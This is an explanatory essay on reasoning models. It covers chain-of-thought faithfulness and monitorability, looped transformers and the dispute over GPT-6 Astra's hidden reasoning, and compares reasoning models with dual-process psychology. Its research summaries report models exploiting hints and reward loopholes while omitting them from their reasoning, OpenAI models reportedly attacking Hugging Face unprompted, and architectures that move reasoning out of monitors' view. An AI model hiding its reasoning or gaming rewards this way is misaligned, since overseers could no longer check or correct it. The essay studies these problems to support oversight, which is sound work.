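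The results of training probably depend on the base model at larger sizes too, because a larger model also needs some successful rollouts to learn from. A stronger base model has more skills to combine and occasionally succeeds on harder problems, so the same kind of training could take it further. The point where the curves cross will probably differ in larger models, since it varied with the benchmark and the length of training even in small ones. Four of the five largest models in Yang's study had more reach than any smaller one, but some of this advantage came from how the software graded their answers.

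In 2026, AI systems found proofs for problems nobody had solved before, but these proofs don't show how much of that ability came from reinforcement learning. The Navier–Stokes run used about 10,000 agents, and running that many can produce solutions that a single attempt rarely would. To measure what reinforcement learning added, researchers would have to give the base model the same tools and number of attempts.

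## How far the written steps show what the model computed

AI companies read their models' chains of thought to find out what the models are doing and why. The case for relying on them goes like this:

1. Some problems take many steps, each of which needs the result of the one before.
2. A transformer can do only a limited number of such steps in one forward pass. To go further, it has to write a result down and read it back.
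3. The words it writes have their ordinary meaning.

If all of this is true, anyone who reads the chain of thought for a hard enough problem will see at least the main steps. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, see this as a fragile opportunity for AI safety. They view the chain as a working part of the model's computation.

Reading models' chains of thought has been useful in practice. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says it can be far more effective for spotting misbehaviour than looking only at actions and outputs. In July 2026, several of OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face without being told to. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the models' chains of thought were one of the only ways to piece together what had happened (Kahn, 2026, *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous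 step*).

The argument applies only to problems too long to solve in one forward pass. On an easier question, the model may compute its answer before it writes anything, and the chain may then have little effect on that answer.

### Faithfulness, causal importance and checkability

Faithfulness is how accurately a chain of thought describes the way the model reached its answer. Suppose a model has to multiply 17 by 24 and writes "17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, so the total is 408". This chain is faithful if the model really got 408 by adding 340 and 68.

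Causal importance is how much the answer depends on the chain. A researcher could test it by changing 68 to 78 in the chain and seeing whether the model now answers 418. A chain is checkable if a reader can follow the written steps to the answer.

A chain can have one of these properties without the others. If the model had memorized the answer 408, its written steps would be easy to check but not causally important. If it needed the steps but wrote them in a private shorthand, they would be causally important, but nobody else could check them. If the prompt had mentioned that the answer key gives 408, the model might have picked steps to reach that number. Those steps would be correct, and the final answer might even depend on them, but the chain would leave out the real reason for the answer.

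Faithfulness is the hardest of these properties to measure, because researchers have to know what produced the answer without relying on the chain. One way they can do this is to introduce the cause themselves.

### Hints that models used but didn't mention

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested whether models' written reasoning acknowledges the hints they use. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours one option or an answer in the question's metadata. If a model switched to the hinted option, the hint had probably caused the switch. The researchers then checked whether the chain of thought mentioned using the hint.

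Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. The unfaithful chains were longer on average than the faithful ones, so the models weren't leaving the hint out just to be brief. Faithfulness was lower on the harder of the two question sets.

Rewarding correct answers in reinforcement learning at first made the chains of thought mention the hints more often, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on the other. In another experiment, the researchers trained models in environments that rewarded following a hint to a wrong answer. The models learned to exploit the hint on more than 99% of prompts, but in most of the environments they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

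These results show that a chain can't be treated as a complete account of why a model gave its answer. They are weaker evidence about long calculations. A model can use a hint within a single forward pass, so it doesn't need to write the hint down, but the argument for reading chains is about steps the model can't do without writing.

### What outcome rewards do to the chain

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, so it doesn't require the model to use its chain at all. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured what happens to the chain under such rewards. They cut each chain short after every token and made the model answer immediately. Their score for causal importance is

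$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T),$$

where $T$ is the length of the chain and $p_k$ is the probability, after the first $k$ tokens, of the answer that the model eventually gave. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Here each distribution has two outcomes, giving that answer or not.

Suppose the model gives its answer with 95% probability after the full chain. If the probability was already 95% at the start, the score is 0. If it stayed at 5% until the end, the score is about 0.71, using logarithms to base 2. If it jumped from 5% to 95% halfway through, the score is about 0.36.

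To measure whether a reader could check the reasoning, the researchers removed the answer from the chain and had GPT-4o-mini infer it from the rest, once with the question and once without. If the two answers matched, the chain counted as sufficient. This test is lenient because a chain can pass with some steps missing.

The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model without previous reasoning training, on 40 tasks from the ReasoningGym collection. During training, causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. By the end, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. On a matrix manipulation task, accuracy could improve while the chains of thought shrank to vague plans. On a geometry task, the model wrote out slopes and equations of lines, and both measures rose.

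A low score doesn't always mean that the chain was useless. A model that found the answer in the first tenth of its chain and spent the rest checking it would score about 0.07, even though it needed that first tenth. But a second experiment supports the researchers' reading. When they trained the same model to answer without a chain, it did about as well or better on tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, so it didn't need to reason in writing on those tasks.

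Where training raised accuracy by more than 50 points, both measures reliably rose. This fits the idea that the written steps matter when a problem requires them. But the models had at most 7 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were probably much easier to solve without written steps than the problems that companies now give their largest models.

Yu and colleagues also raised both measures, either by fine-tuning the model on a few good chains before reinforcement learning or by adding rewards for the two properties. The added rewards did not change accuracy. But many developers are wary of rewarding anything about the chain. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) explains that a model rewarded only for outcomes has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in its chain. He says OpenAI hid o1's chains from users mainly to protect the chains from pressure to look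 acceptable. Rewarding a model for depending on the text may be safer than rewarding it for what the text contains, but experiments on small models can't show whether it is.

### Mazes with the wrong working

A chain of thought could affect a model's answer without its words having their ordinary meaning. Stechly, Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Semantics* (2025) by training small transformers from scratch to find routes through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a record of a standard search algorithm exploring it, and the route. The record follows strict rules, so a program could check every step a model wrote.

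Models trained on correct search records often wrote an invalid search and then gave a correct route. Next, the researchers trained models on mazes paired with the search records of different mazes. These models did about as well as those trained on correct records, and sometimes better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. The search they wrote described another maze, so it was not the method they used to find the route.

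It isn't clear why the mismatched records did so little harm. They may have worked partly like filler tokens, which give the network extra positions to compute at. The route is also a sequence of written moves, so the models could do some of the work step by step in the answer.

The experiment shows that useful intermediate text can be meaningless to a reader, but it doesn't show that this is common in reasoning models. The maze models learned their notation only from these examples, whereas a language model has learned from an enormous amount of text in which words have their usual meanings. In the permutation experiment by Li and colleagues, by contrast, the networks succeeded only when they could read back their partial results. Gandhi and colleagues' result was in between, because Llama learned useful habits as well from examples with wrong answers as from examples with correct answers,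 but not from meaningless placeholders.

Words could also lose their ordinary meanings during training. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese because nothing in its reward discouraged it. The talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* lists drift away from readable English as a possible effect of large-scale reinforcement learning. Models already use some words in unusual ways, though it is unclear how much this interferes with monitoring.

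### Applying the same layers twice

How much a model needs to write its steps down depends on how much computation it can do before it produces each token. A recurrent-depth network, also called a looped transformer, can do more because it passes each token through the same layers more than once. The idea goes back at least to the Universal Transformer of 2018.

Raschka uses Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model from July 2026 with 22 layers, as an example. After a token has gone through all 22 layers, the model runs the result through the same layers a second time, so the 23rd step uses the parameters of layer 1 again. Each token therefore goes through 44 steps, but the model stores parameters for only 22 layers.

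Looping saves memory for parameters but not much else. Training and using the model take about as much arithmetic as with 44 different layers. The key–value cache, which stores attention data for earlier tokens, is also just as large, because a layer produces different data on each pass. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing one cache between the passes, which halved its size but made the model worse. A third pass brought small gains that they didn't consider worth the extra computation.

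Other designs vary the number of passes through the layers. ByteDance's Ouro-Thinking applies 48 layers four times, for a total of 192 layer applications. Mixture-of-Recursions, a 2025 design, uses a small trained router to set the number of passes for each token. This design did worse than an ordinary transformer at the smallest model size tested and often better at larger sizes.

In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), Jonas Geiping and colleagues describe a model they built that can use many more passes. Latent reasoning means working on a problem in the network's internal states without writing the steps as text. The model has 3.5 billion parameters and was trained on 800 billion tokens. Its layers consist of two opening layers, four that repeat, and two closing layers. The number of repeats varied at random during training so that whoever runs the finished model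 can choose how many to use. A token goes through 36 layer applications with 8 repeats, and 260 with 64 repeats.

The benefit depended on the task. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick a sensible continuation of an everyday description, results mostly levelled off after about eight repeats. Results on GSM8K's word problems and a set of programming problems kept improving with more repeats. This is what one would expect if the repeats did some of the computation that written steps would otherwise do, though the model can still write a chain of thought.

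According to Raschka, a 2025 study called *Beyond Parameters* similarly found that looping barely changed how much information a model could memorize but improved its results on multi-step mathematics problems.

### Looped and ordinary models at equal compute

A looped model that beats an ordinary one may simply have used more computation. *SMELT*, a paper from September 2026, controls for this. It applies the middle half of the layers twice and makes the network narrower to offset the extra computation. It then adds parameters that the model uses only for some tokens, so that the total number of parameters matches the ordinary model's, and keeps the cache a similar size.

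Looped models still did better in experiments with up to 54 billion parameters, not counting the ones that represent the vocabulary. According to Raschka, the researchers estimate from fitted curves that a looped model needs 6.8% to 18% less training compute than an unlooped one to predict text equally well. That is a worthwhile saving for a company that spends heavily on training. But the comparison measured how well the models predict text, which doesn't show how much reasoning they can do without writing.

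A model that loops through its layers a fixed number of times still has to write out intermediate steps on long enough problems. A network with 100 layers can do at most 100 layer computations in sequence, each depending on the last, between one written token and the next. Going through the layers twice raises that limit to 200. On a problem like repeated squaring, the model could then do roughly twice as many squarings before it had to write a result, but a problem that takes thousands of squarings would still need a written chain. This limit would no longer apply if the number of loops could grow with the problem.

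The *Full-bandwidth transformer*, from August 2026, goes further by feeding the last layer's internal state into the next forward pass along with the written token. Unwritten work could then continue across the whole chain, which more directly challenges the claim that long reasoning has to pass through text. A base model with 1 billion parameters wrote shorter chains with this design and was at least as accurate on 500 MATH problems. The chains were no longer shorter after the researchers fine-tuned the model to follow instructions, and Raschka notes that the experiment didn't test whether the shorter chains were less faithful.

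Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes comparing such designs by estimating how much serial computation a system can do without writing it out in readable language. Anyone who knows the architecture, the training recipe and how the company plans to run the model could calculate this before training begins. Because the estimate only covers what a model could compute, researchers would still need to test what it actually does without a chain of thought.

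### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI had used a technique that improved the model but would make it reveal less of its thinking. According to Hashim, the report relied on an anonymous source who knew about Astra's development and identified the technique as recurrent depth.

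Many safety researchers were alarmed. Hashim quotes one, Ryan Greenblatt, who thought it might be the worst setback for AI safety so far if the report was accurate. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, thought the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Several experts in Kahn's article worried more about the precedent than about Astra itself. If other companies copied the technique and took it further, models might eventually do nearly all their reasoning out of sight.

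Pachocki replied that the depth of the computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". GPT-4 dates from 2023, before reasoning models, and could do little in a single step. If Astra can do at most about twice as much, it still has to write out long calculations. But depth only limits how many operations a model can do in sequence, and a newer network could fit much more useful reasoning into the same depth.

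The statement doesn't settle whether Astra uses loops either, since a model with twice as many ordinary layers would also fit it. Hashim points out that Pachocki didn't deny that Astra uses them. When Hashim asked OpenAI for more detail, the company referred him back to the same post. Kahn writes that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said they had limited the use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible, which would amount to admitting that Astra uses it. After the release, Raschka wrote that looping was highly likely but still officially unconfirmed.

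OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that some changes to a model's architecture improve its reasoning without a chain of thought. OpenAI expects monitoring to get harder as models become more intelligent, though it calls its measures imperfect.

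### Architecture, ability and shorter chains

Pachocki had said in September that the decline in monitoring didn't depend on changes in architecture. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reports that Tomek Korbak, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, also attributed the decline to models' greater intelligence rather than to architecture. The November findings make it harder to dismiss architecture altogether, but they don't contradict these statements, because looping could make the problem somewhat worse even if the problem would exist without it.

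Better evidence supports the idea that newer models can do more in each forward pass. The November study found that base models that predict text better (those with lower perplexity) also reason better without a chain of thought. Pachocki likewise writes that improved pretraining has made models much smarter even when they don't reason in words. He gives two other causes. Models have gained more control over their own reasoning, and they now mix it with tool use and messages to people and other AIs. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning unsupervised.

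Raschka emphasizes the length of the chains. Astra doesn't always write less than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it uses fewer tokens to reach the same accuracy. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes and so has less to correct in writing. Nobody suspects GPT-5.6 Luna or the larger Sol of hiding anything, and they differ in the same way, with Luna using 80% more tokens than Sol for similar results. In its account of Astra, OpenAI also links the decline mostly to shorter and less informative chains.

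But a shorter chain could also result from looping or better pretraining, since either may let a model do more per forward pass and so need fewer written steps. A reader loses little when a short chain leaves out only dead ends, but much more when it leaves out steps the answer depended on. Counting tokens can't distinguish the two cases.

Researchers could separate these causes by training a looped model and an ordinary model on the same data until they predict text equally well. They could then compare how many problems each model solves without writing out steps, and how much its answers change when someone edits the chain. The models in *SMELT* would be a good place to start. Only OpenAI could do this for Astra, because outsiders have neither its parameters nor a version without the disputed technique.

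## Kahneman's two systems as a description of reasoning models

People often describe the change from ordinary language models to reasoning models as a move from System 1 to System 2. The labels come from research on human judgement, where psychologists still disagree about what separates the two. AI researchers have used the labels in several senses, and whether the comparison is misleading can depend on which one is meant.

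### Fast and slow thinking in people

In *Of 2 Minds*, an excerpt from his 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman describes System 1 as automatic and quick, with little effort and no sense of control. People use it to answer 2 + 2 or recognize an angry face. System 2 gives attention to mental work that requires effort, such as multiplying 17 by 24. Most people can't see that answer at once, so they have to recall the method, carry out the steps in order and remember the intermediate results. Their pupils widen while they do it.

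In Kahneman's account, all slow activities need attention, and people do them badly when something else takes it away. You can chat while driving on an empty road, but you shouldn't multiply 17 by 24 while turning into heavy traffic. Fast thinking can still be very skilled. For example, a chess master finds strong moves automatically after years of practice.

Kahneman took the names System 1 and System 2 from the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West, who used them around 2000 as neutral headings for properties that many older theories had described. They wanted partly to explain why a minority of people avoid well-known errors of judgement. *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013) reports that on many such tasks, people who answer correctly tend to score higher on intelligence tests than people who give the most common answer. This makes sense if the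 common answer comes easily and replacing it takes mental capacity.

Kahneman calls the two systems "fictitious characters" and warns that neither corresponds to any one part of the brain. The sentence "System 2 calculates products" is shorthand for saying that mental arithmetic is voluntary, takes effort and is associated with dilated pupils. It doesn't explain how anyone multiplies. Similarly, attributing System 2 to o1 could at most describe how the model behaves. An explanation of that behavior would have to come from the model's layers, its written tokens and its training.

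### The bat-and-ball problem

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Most people first think of 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. If the ball costs $x$ dollars, then

$$x + (x + 1) = 1.10,$$

so $2x = 0.10$ and the ball costs 5 cents.

The traditional explanation is that fast thinking produces the answer 10 cents, and people who answer 5 cents have used slow thinking to check and correct it. *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (De Neys, 2023) reviews experiments that test this explanation by asking for two answers. Participants first have to answer immediately, often while memorizing something, and then answer again with as much time as they like.

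People who ended with 5 cents had often given that answer the first time, whereas under the traditional explanation most of them would have started with 10. Preventing people from deliberating also lowers accuracy less than one might expect. In one of the largest studies, time pressure and similar constraints reduced it from 62% to 52% on a range of such problems.

People who give the wrong answer often seem to sense a problem too. They tend to take longer and feel less confident than they do on a version without the trap. De Neys concedes that no experiment can completely rule out deliberation before the first answer, but making the deadlines tighter and the memory task harder typically doesn't change the results. Slow thinking can correct a wrong first answer, but most people who get these problems right seem to get them right the first time.

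### What separates the two kinds of thinking

Evans and Stanovich now write about Type 1 and Type 2 processes instead of systems, because the word "system" suggests that exactly two systems in the brain carry out all thinking. A Type 1 process runs by itself once something triggers it and doesn't need working memory, the limited store that holds information while people use it. A Type 2 process needs working memory and makes hypothetical thinking possible. To think hypothetically, people have to keep what they are supposing separate from what they believe, which Stanovich calls cognitive decoupling.

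The other familiar contrasts, such as fast and slow, unconscious and conscious, or parallel and serial, usually hold, but not always. Evans and Stanovich also reject the popular idea that fast thinking causes all errors and slow thinking is always right, since a person can apply the wrong rule slowly and carefully.

Some of their evidence comes from arguments whose logic conflicts with common sense. One such argument is that no addictive things are inexpensive and some cigarettes are inexpensive, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow. In experiments, 71% of people accepted the argument, while only 10% accepted one of the same form with an unbelievable conclusion. Time pressure, or a second task that occupies working memory, makes people rely more on belief and less on logic. If these conditions only made the problem harder, people would guess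 more and rely less on both.

In 2018 the psychologists David Melnikoff and John Bargh argued that researchers should abandon the classification because its features don't reliably occur together. The essay *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* discusses their counterexamples. A skilled typist hits the right keys without conscious attention, but only when intending to type something. In the bat-and-ball problem, people can't stop 10 cents from coming to mind first, which is typical of fast thinking. But that answer comes only to someone who is trying to solve the problem, and intention is supposed to belong to slow thinking.

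Gordon Pennycook and four colleagues, including De Neys, Evans and Stanovich, replied that they no longer believed in the long list of features, and that a theory needs only one feature that divides thinking into two kinds. Melnikoff and Bargh (2018), in *The Insidious Number Two*, answered that a feature that doesn't occur with any others can't predict anything. They also quoted papers in which the defenders still described speed, effortlessness and autonomy as occurring together.

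The rejoinder is right that a theory needs some correlations to be useful, but the experiments on belief and logic test one. In these experiments, the need for working memory, which Evans and Stanovich treat as the defining feature, correctly predicts which answers get worse when something else occupies working memory. This supports a narrower theory than the one in most popular accounts.

De Neys raises a different problem, which is how the mind knows when to slow down. If slow thinking starts when the fast answer conflicts with the slow one, the mind needs the slow answer before slow thinking has started. A third system that compared the two answers would need it too. Running slow thinking all the time would waste the effort that fast thinking is supposed to save. De Neys solves this by dropping the assumption that only slow thinking can produce the right answer. If fast thinking suggests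 both 5 cents and 10 cents for the bat-and-ball problem, with similar strength, the resulting uncertainty can trigger slow thinking.

### How AI researchers borrowed the terms

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, gave the labels an exact meaning in a program that learned to play Hex. System 1 was a neural network that chose a move without looking ahead, and System 2 was a tree search. Their method, an early form of expert iteration, repeats a loop:

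1. The network plays against itself to produce a set of positions.
2. The tree search, guided by the network, works out good moves in those positions.
3. The network trains to imitate the search.
4. The improved network guides the next round of search.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, gave a lecture in 2019 about moving from System 1 to System 2 deep learning. He was more interested in the form of the thoughts than in search. *ThinkSum* (2022) summarizes this sense of System 2 as working with a sparse set of concepts that people can describe in language.

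Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, used the labels in a 2023 introduction to language models to describe how long a model spends on a question. He said that the models of the day had only a System 1, since they produced each token at about the same pace however hard the question was. He wanted a model that could take 30 minutes over a question and give a better answer. Noam Brown, who worked on o1, has used the labels in a similar way, comparing a poker program that acts at once with one that searches before it bets.

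Surveys extended the terms further. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) applies them to tasks and classes translation and simple question answering as System 1. *From System 1 to System 2* (2025) applies them to whole models. It describes ordinary models as fast decision-makers and says o1 and R1 closely mimic System 2, which it associates with accuracy and less bias. *Learning to Play* (2026) applies them to schools of research, linking System 1 to machine learning and System 2 to planning and symbols.

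These meanings conflict. When R1 thinks before translating a sentence, the 2024 survey would call the task System 1, while the 2025 survey would call the model System 2. The 2025 survey also includes accuracy in its definition of slow thinking, a mistake that Evans and Stanovich warn about. Under that definition, a long chain of thought that led a model to abandon a right answer wouldn't count as slow thinking.

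### Comparing the features one at a time

Speed is a weak basis for comparing reasoning models with Kahneman's two systems. A reasoning model usually takes longer to answer, but it writes each token of its chain of thought about as quickly as a token of a direct answer. A chip twice as fast would halve the time without making the reasoning any more intuitive. Drawing samples in parallel also adds computation with almost no extra delay, so a model can think more without taking much longer.

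**Serial order** fits much better. Kahneman says that only System 2 can build thoughts in an orderly series of steps, and a chain of thought lets a network carry out more steps in series than its layers alone allow. But an ordinary model that explains its answer also writes one token after another. Serial order therefore distinguishes a chain of thought from a single forward pass, but it does not distinguish reasoning models from all other models.

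**Effort** works differently in people and models. People have limited attention, so demanding tasks interfere with each other. A company can run thousands of copies of a model at once without the arithmetic in one conversation disturbing another. People also tend to avoid effort, which is one reason they answer 10 cents to the bat-and-ball problem. Training doesn't give a model this tendency unless it penalizes long chains of thought.

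An effort setting also doesn't match the boundary between the two types well. Evans and Stanovich distinguish types of thinking from modes, which are styles of slow thinking that vary by degree. For example, someone can follow the same rules carefully or casually. Raising a model's effort from low to high usually changes how much it writes, which looks more like a change of mode than of type.

**Working memory** matters most because it is part of the definition. A chain of thought stores intermediate results for later use, which resembles pencil and paper at least as much as human working memory. People can keep only a few items in mind and soon forget them, while a model's context can hold many thousands of tokens that stay unchanged. Ordinary models also read their own earlier text this way, so doing so isn't by itself evidence of a separate type of process.

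A chain of thought can also serve some of the functions of cognitive decoupling. In the earlier puzzle about two numbers, the model tried 4 and 6 without offering them as the answer, so it treated them as a supposition, at least in its visible behaviour.

**Awareness** is of little help in comparing people with models. Nobody has a test for whether a model is aware of anything, and Evans and Stanovich leave consciousness out of their definition because it is hard to define and both types of thinking have conscious and unconscious aspects. It is easier to compare what people and models report about their reasoning. People do something similar to the models that used a hint without mentioning it. In a well-known puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule, people tend to pick the cards that the rule mentions, then justify the choice by appealing to logic.

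Reasoning models can detect a wrong first answer, which is central to the traditional picture, but getting the first answer right may matter more. When Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini to correct itself, most of the gain came from getting the first attempt right more often. Similarly, in the two-answer experiments, people who finished with the right answer had often started with it.

Reasoning models are also a working example of the switch that De Neys asks about. The marker that ends the thinking stage is an ordinary token, and training has adjusted its probability according to which chains of thought led to rewards. The model can therefore end slow thinking with a single fast step, without having to compare its current answer with the one that more thinking would produce. This shows that such a switch is possible, though brains may work differently.

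### One network, fast steps and practised answers

A reasoning model can use the same parameters whether or not it thinks first, as Qwen3 does. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) fills the thinking section with a short dummy text, so that a model trained to think goes straight to its solution. On MiniF2F, a collection of formal theorem-proving problems, one attempt with full thinking solved 34.8% and used about 744,000 tokens in total. Several attempts without thinking solved 36.4% with about 190,000 tokens, in less than a sixth of the time.

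This result shows that a model keeps much of its ability when the thinking stage is turned off, which would be surprising if training had attached a separate reasoning system to the old model. It doesn't show that intuition works better than deliberation, because the solutions still contained written steps and a proof checker picked out the successful attempts.

Kahneman uses the two systems only to describe behaviour, so shared parameters don't conflict with his account, but they are harder to reconcile with a literal reading of the systems. Evans and Stanovich expect the two types of thinking to involve different brain systems, and they cite imaging studies in which different regions were active when people answered by logic and when they answered by belief. The equivalent evidence in a model would be patterns of internal activity that appear when it reasons through a problem but not when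 it answers the same problem directly.

A chain of thought may count as slow thinking even though each token comes from a forward pass, which Karpathy compared to System 1. The essay on working memory suggests that human slow thinking may also consist of fast steps linked through working memory. To multiply 17 by 24, a person might automatically recall that 10 × 24 is 240, hold that result in mind, and go on to the next piece. *Toward dual-process theory 3.0* (Frankish, 2023) similarly proposes that System 1 starts, generates and sustains System 2 thinking.

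On this view the analogy still holds, but the boundary between the two types matters less. A critic could say that there is only one kind of process, which people and models use once or many times. *Only One?* (2013) raises a related objection to Evans and Stanovich, arguing that their final model looks much like the single-process theory they oppose. A language model does produce every token by the same process. Distinguishing one pass from a long series of passes is still useful, because the series can solve longer problems.

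Practice further complicates the two-system description because it can turn slow reasoning into quick answers. *ThinkSum* describes how repeated use compresses the work of System 2 into System 1 intuitions. Anthony and colleagues measured this in the board game Hex by training a network to copy a tree search that ran 10,000 simulated games before each move. Without any lookahead, the trained network won 87 of 162 games against that search.

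Something similar may happen in people. Thompson and colleagues (2018) found that statistics interfered with the judgements of people with high cognitive capacity even when they were asked to judge by belief. For these people, probabilities may come to mind more readily than stereotypes. Whether a problem calls for fast or slow thinking therefore depends on the person and how much practice they have had, so no fixed list of System 1 and System 2 tasks can be right for everyone.

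Distillation in the usual sense doesn't necessarily have this effect. The small models that DeepSeek trained on R1's solutions learned to write long chains of their own, so their reasoning was still slow. To make it fast, developers would have to train a model to give final answers without the steps, which can't work for problems too long for a single pass.

### Comparing models with people

Before reasoning models existed, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, tested OpenAI's models on problems like the one about the bat and ball. They also used semantic illusions, which are questions with an easily missed false assumption, such as "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" (the ark was Noah's). GPT-3 made the mistakes that people tend to make, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 mostly avoided them.

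The newer models often wrote out steps without being asked, but in the 2023 version of the study they remained accurate even when the researchers prevented them from doing so. Their quick answers had improved, so a right answer to the bat-and-ball problem is poor evidence of slow thinking in a model, just as it is in a person. The original problem is also so famous that the answer probably appears many times in a current model's training data.

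In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025), Andrea de Varda and colleagues counted the tokens in R1's chains of thought and compared them with the time people took on the same problems. Problems with longer chains also tended to take people longer, both among problems of one kind and across different kinds. The published study covered seven tasks and found the same pattern in five other open models. According to MIT News, arithmetic was the least demanding task for both people and models, and the most demanding was a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer how one coloured grid turns into another.

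The result is interesting because nobody trained R1 to match human response times. But it could hold even if people and models think in completely different ways, because a problem that needs more steps takes more work for almost anything that solves it in steps. Both a child and a simple program that add two numbers digit by digit take longer when the numbers are longer.

*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) summarizes related objections from critics. Some doubted that brains and reasoning models use corresponding algorithms, and another questioned whether the length of a chain measures effort. Its researchers found a similar match when people and models inferred explanations. They treat the match as an observed pattern that may reflect similar constraints, and make no claim about mechanisms. De Varda's team made a similar reply. The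 McGovern Institute, where they work, adds that the chains often contain errors or nonsense even when the answer is right, so the computation probably happens in a form other than language.

The match is also weak evidence on whether there are two kinds of thinking. Effort rises with difficulty in both people and models, but it would also do so if there were only a single process. A better test would look for an abrupt change, such as the point at which people suddenly start to deliberate, and check whether models change their behaviour at the same point.

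*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) reports that changing a model's effort setting doesn't change how well its chain lengths match human response times. As the title suggests, the setting may mainly limit the total amount of thinking rather than change which problems get the most thought. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) separates recognizing that a problem is hard from deciding to think about it for longer, and finds that people disengage where reasoning models keep going.

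### Rival descriptions

Anthony and colleagues' idea does not depend on psychology. One can describe a reasoning model as a search guided by learned intuition, in which training supplies good suggestions and extra computation explores them. Unlike the two-systems picture, this description predicts that training and search can replace each other at a measurable rate, as Jones found in Hex. It also predicts that better intuition makes search more productive. In Anthony and colleagues' experiments, a search guided by the network won 97% of its games against the same search without guidance. Guidance halved the search's speed, but doubling the unguided search's simulations raised its own win rate only to 56%.

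The search description suits a model that tries one approach after another on a mathematics problem. It suits long addition less well, because the model isn't choosing among possibilities. The model needs the written steps there because each result depends on the one before.

Another alternative is the distinction between habit and planning. In reinforcement learning, a model-free agent repeats actions that earned rewards in the past, while a model-based agent uses a model of its environment to predict what its actions will lead to. Psychologists tell the two apart by changing the value of a reward. If a rat has learned to press a lever for food and the food then becomes unpleasant, a planning rat should stop pressing at once, but a rat acting from habit will carry on for a while.

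This predicts that the clearest differences will appear when a familiar problem changes. Suppose the bat costs $1, instead of $1 more than the ball. The ball now costs 10 cents, but a model that has learned the famous answer by habit would still answer 5 cents. Thinking should help if the model uses it to work out the consequences of the new wording. But reasoning models can also think slowly without planning, while the two-systems picture tends to treat slow thinking and planning as the same thing. For example, QwQ-32B-Preview wrote 13 solutions for 2 + 3, which looks like a habit that earned rewards on harder problems.

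Botos, Kumar and colleagues, in *Human-like learning in reasoning models*, compare model-free agents, model-based agents and a reasoning model with people learning to play unfamiliar games, using both the people's choices and recordings of their brain activity. This kind of comparison can distinguish kinds of planning and learning that would all be called "System 2".

A third description treats thinking as a purchase. A sensible agent should continue as long as the expected improvement in its answer is worth more than the cost of the extra computation. Suppose the chance of having solved a problem after $t$ tokens is $1 - e^{-t/\tau}$, where a larger $\tau$ means a harder problem. If a right answer is worth $V$ and each token costs $c$, the best time to stop is

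$$t^* = \tau \ln\frac{V}{c\tau},$$

or immediately if this is negative.

If a right answer is worth $1 and tokens cost $50 per million, the best number of tokens to spend is about 3,000 on an easy problem with $\tau = 1{,}000$ and about 6,900 on a harder one with $\tau = 10{,}000$. The best number falls to about 4,300 at $\tau = 15{,}000$, and at $\tau = 20{,}000$ the problem isn't worth starting. If the right answer to that last problem were worth $2, the best number would be about 13,900.

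In the two-systems picture, hard problems call for slow thinking, but the picture doesn't specify how much or when to give up. If thinkers weigh the benefit of more thinking against the effort, thinking should first rise with difficulty and then fall, and higher stakes should move the point of giving up. This could also explain why people disengage and models persist, since thinking takes people time and effort, while a model rewarded only for right answers isn't penalized for extra tokens up to its limit.

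That explanation can't be complete, because some of the models Apple tested wrote less on the largest puzzles even though they had tokens left. Developers could test it by training two copies of a model, only one with a length penalty. If penalizing longer thinking causes the effect, the copy with the penalty should stop sooner on problems it has little chance of solving, but still think longer on moderately hard problems than on easy ones.
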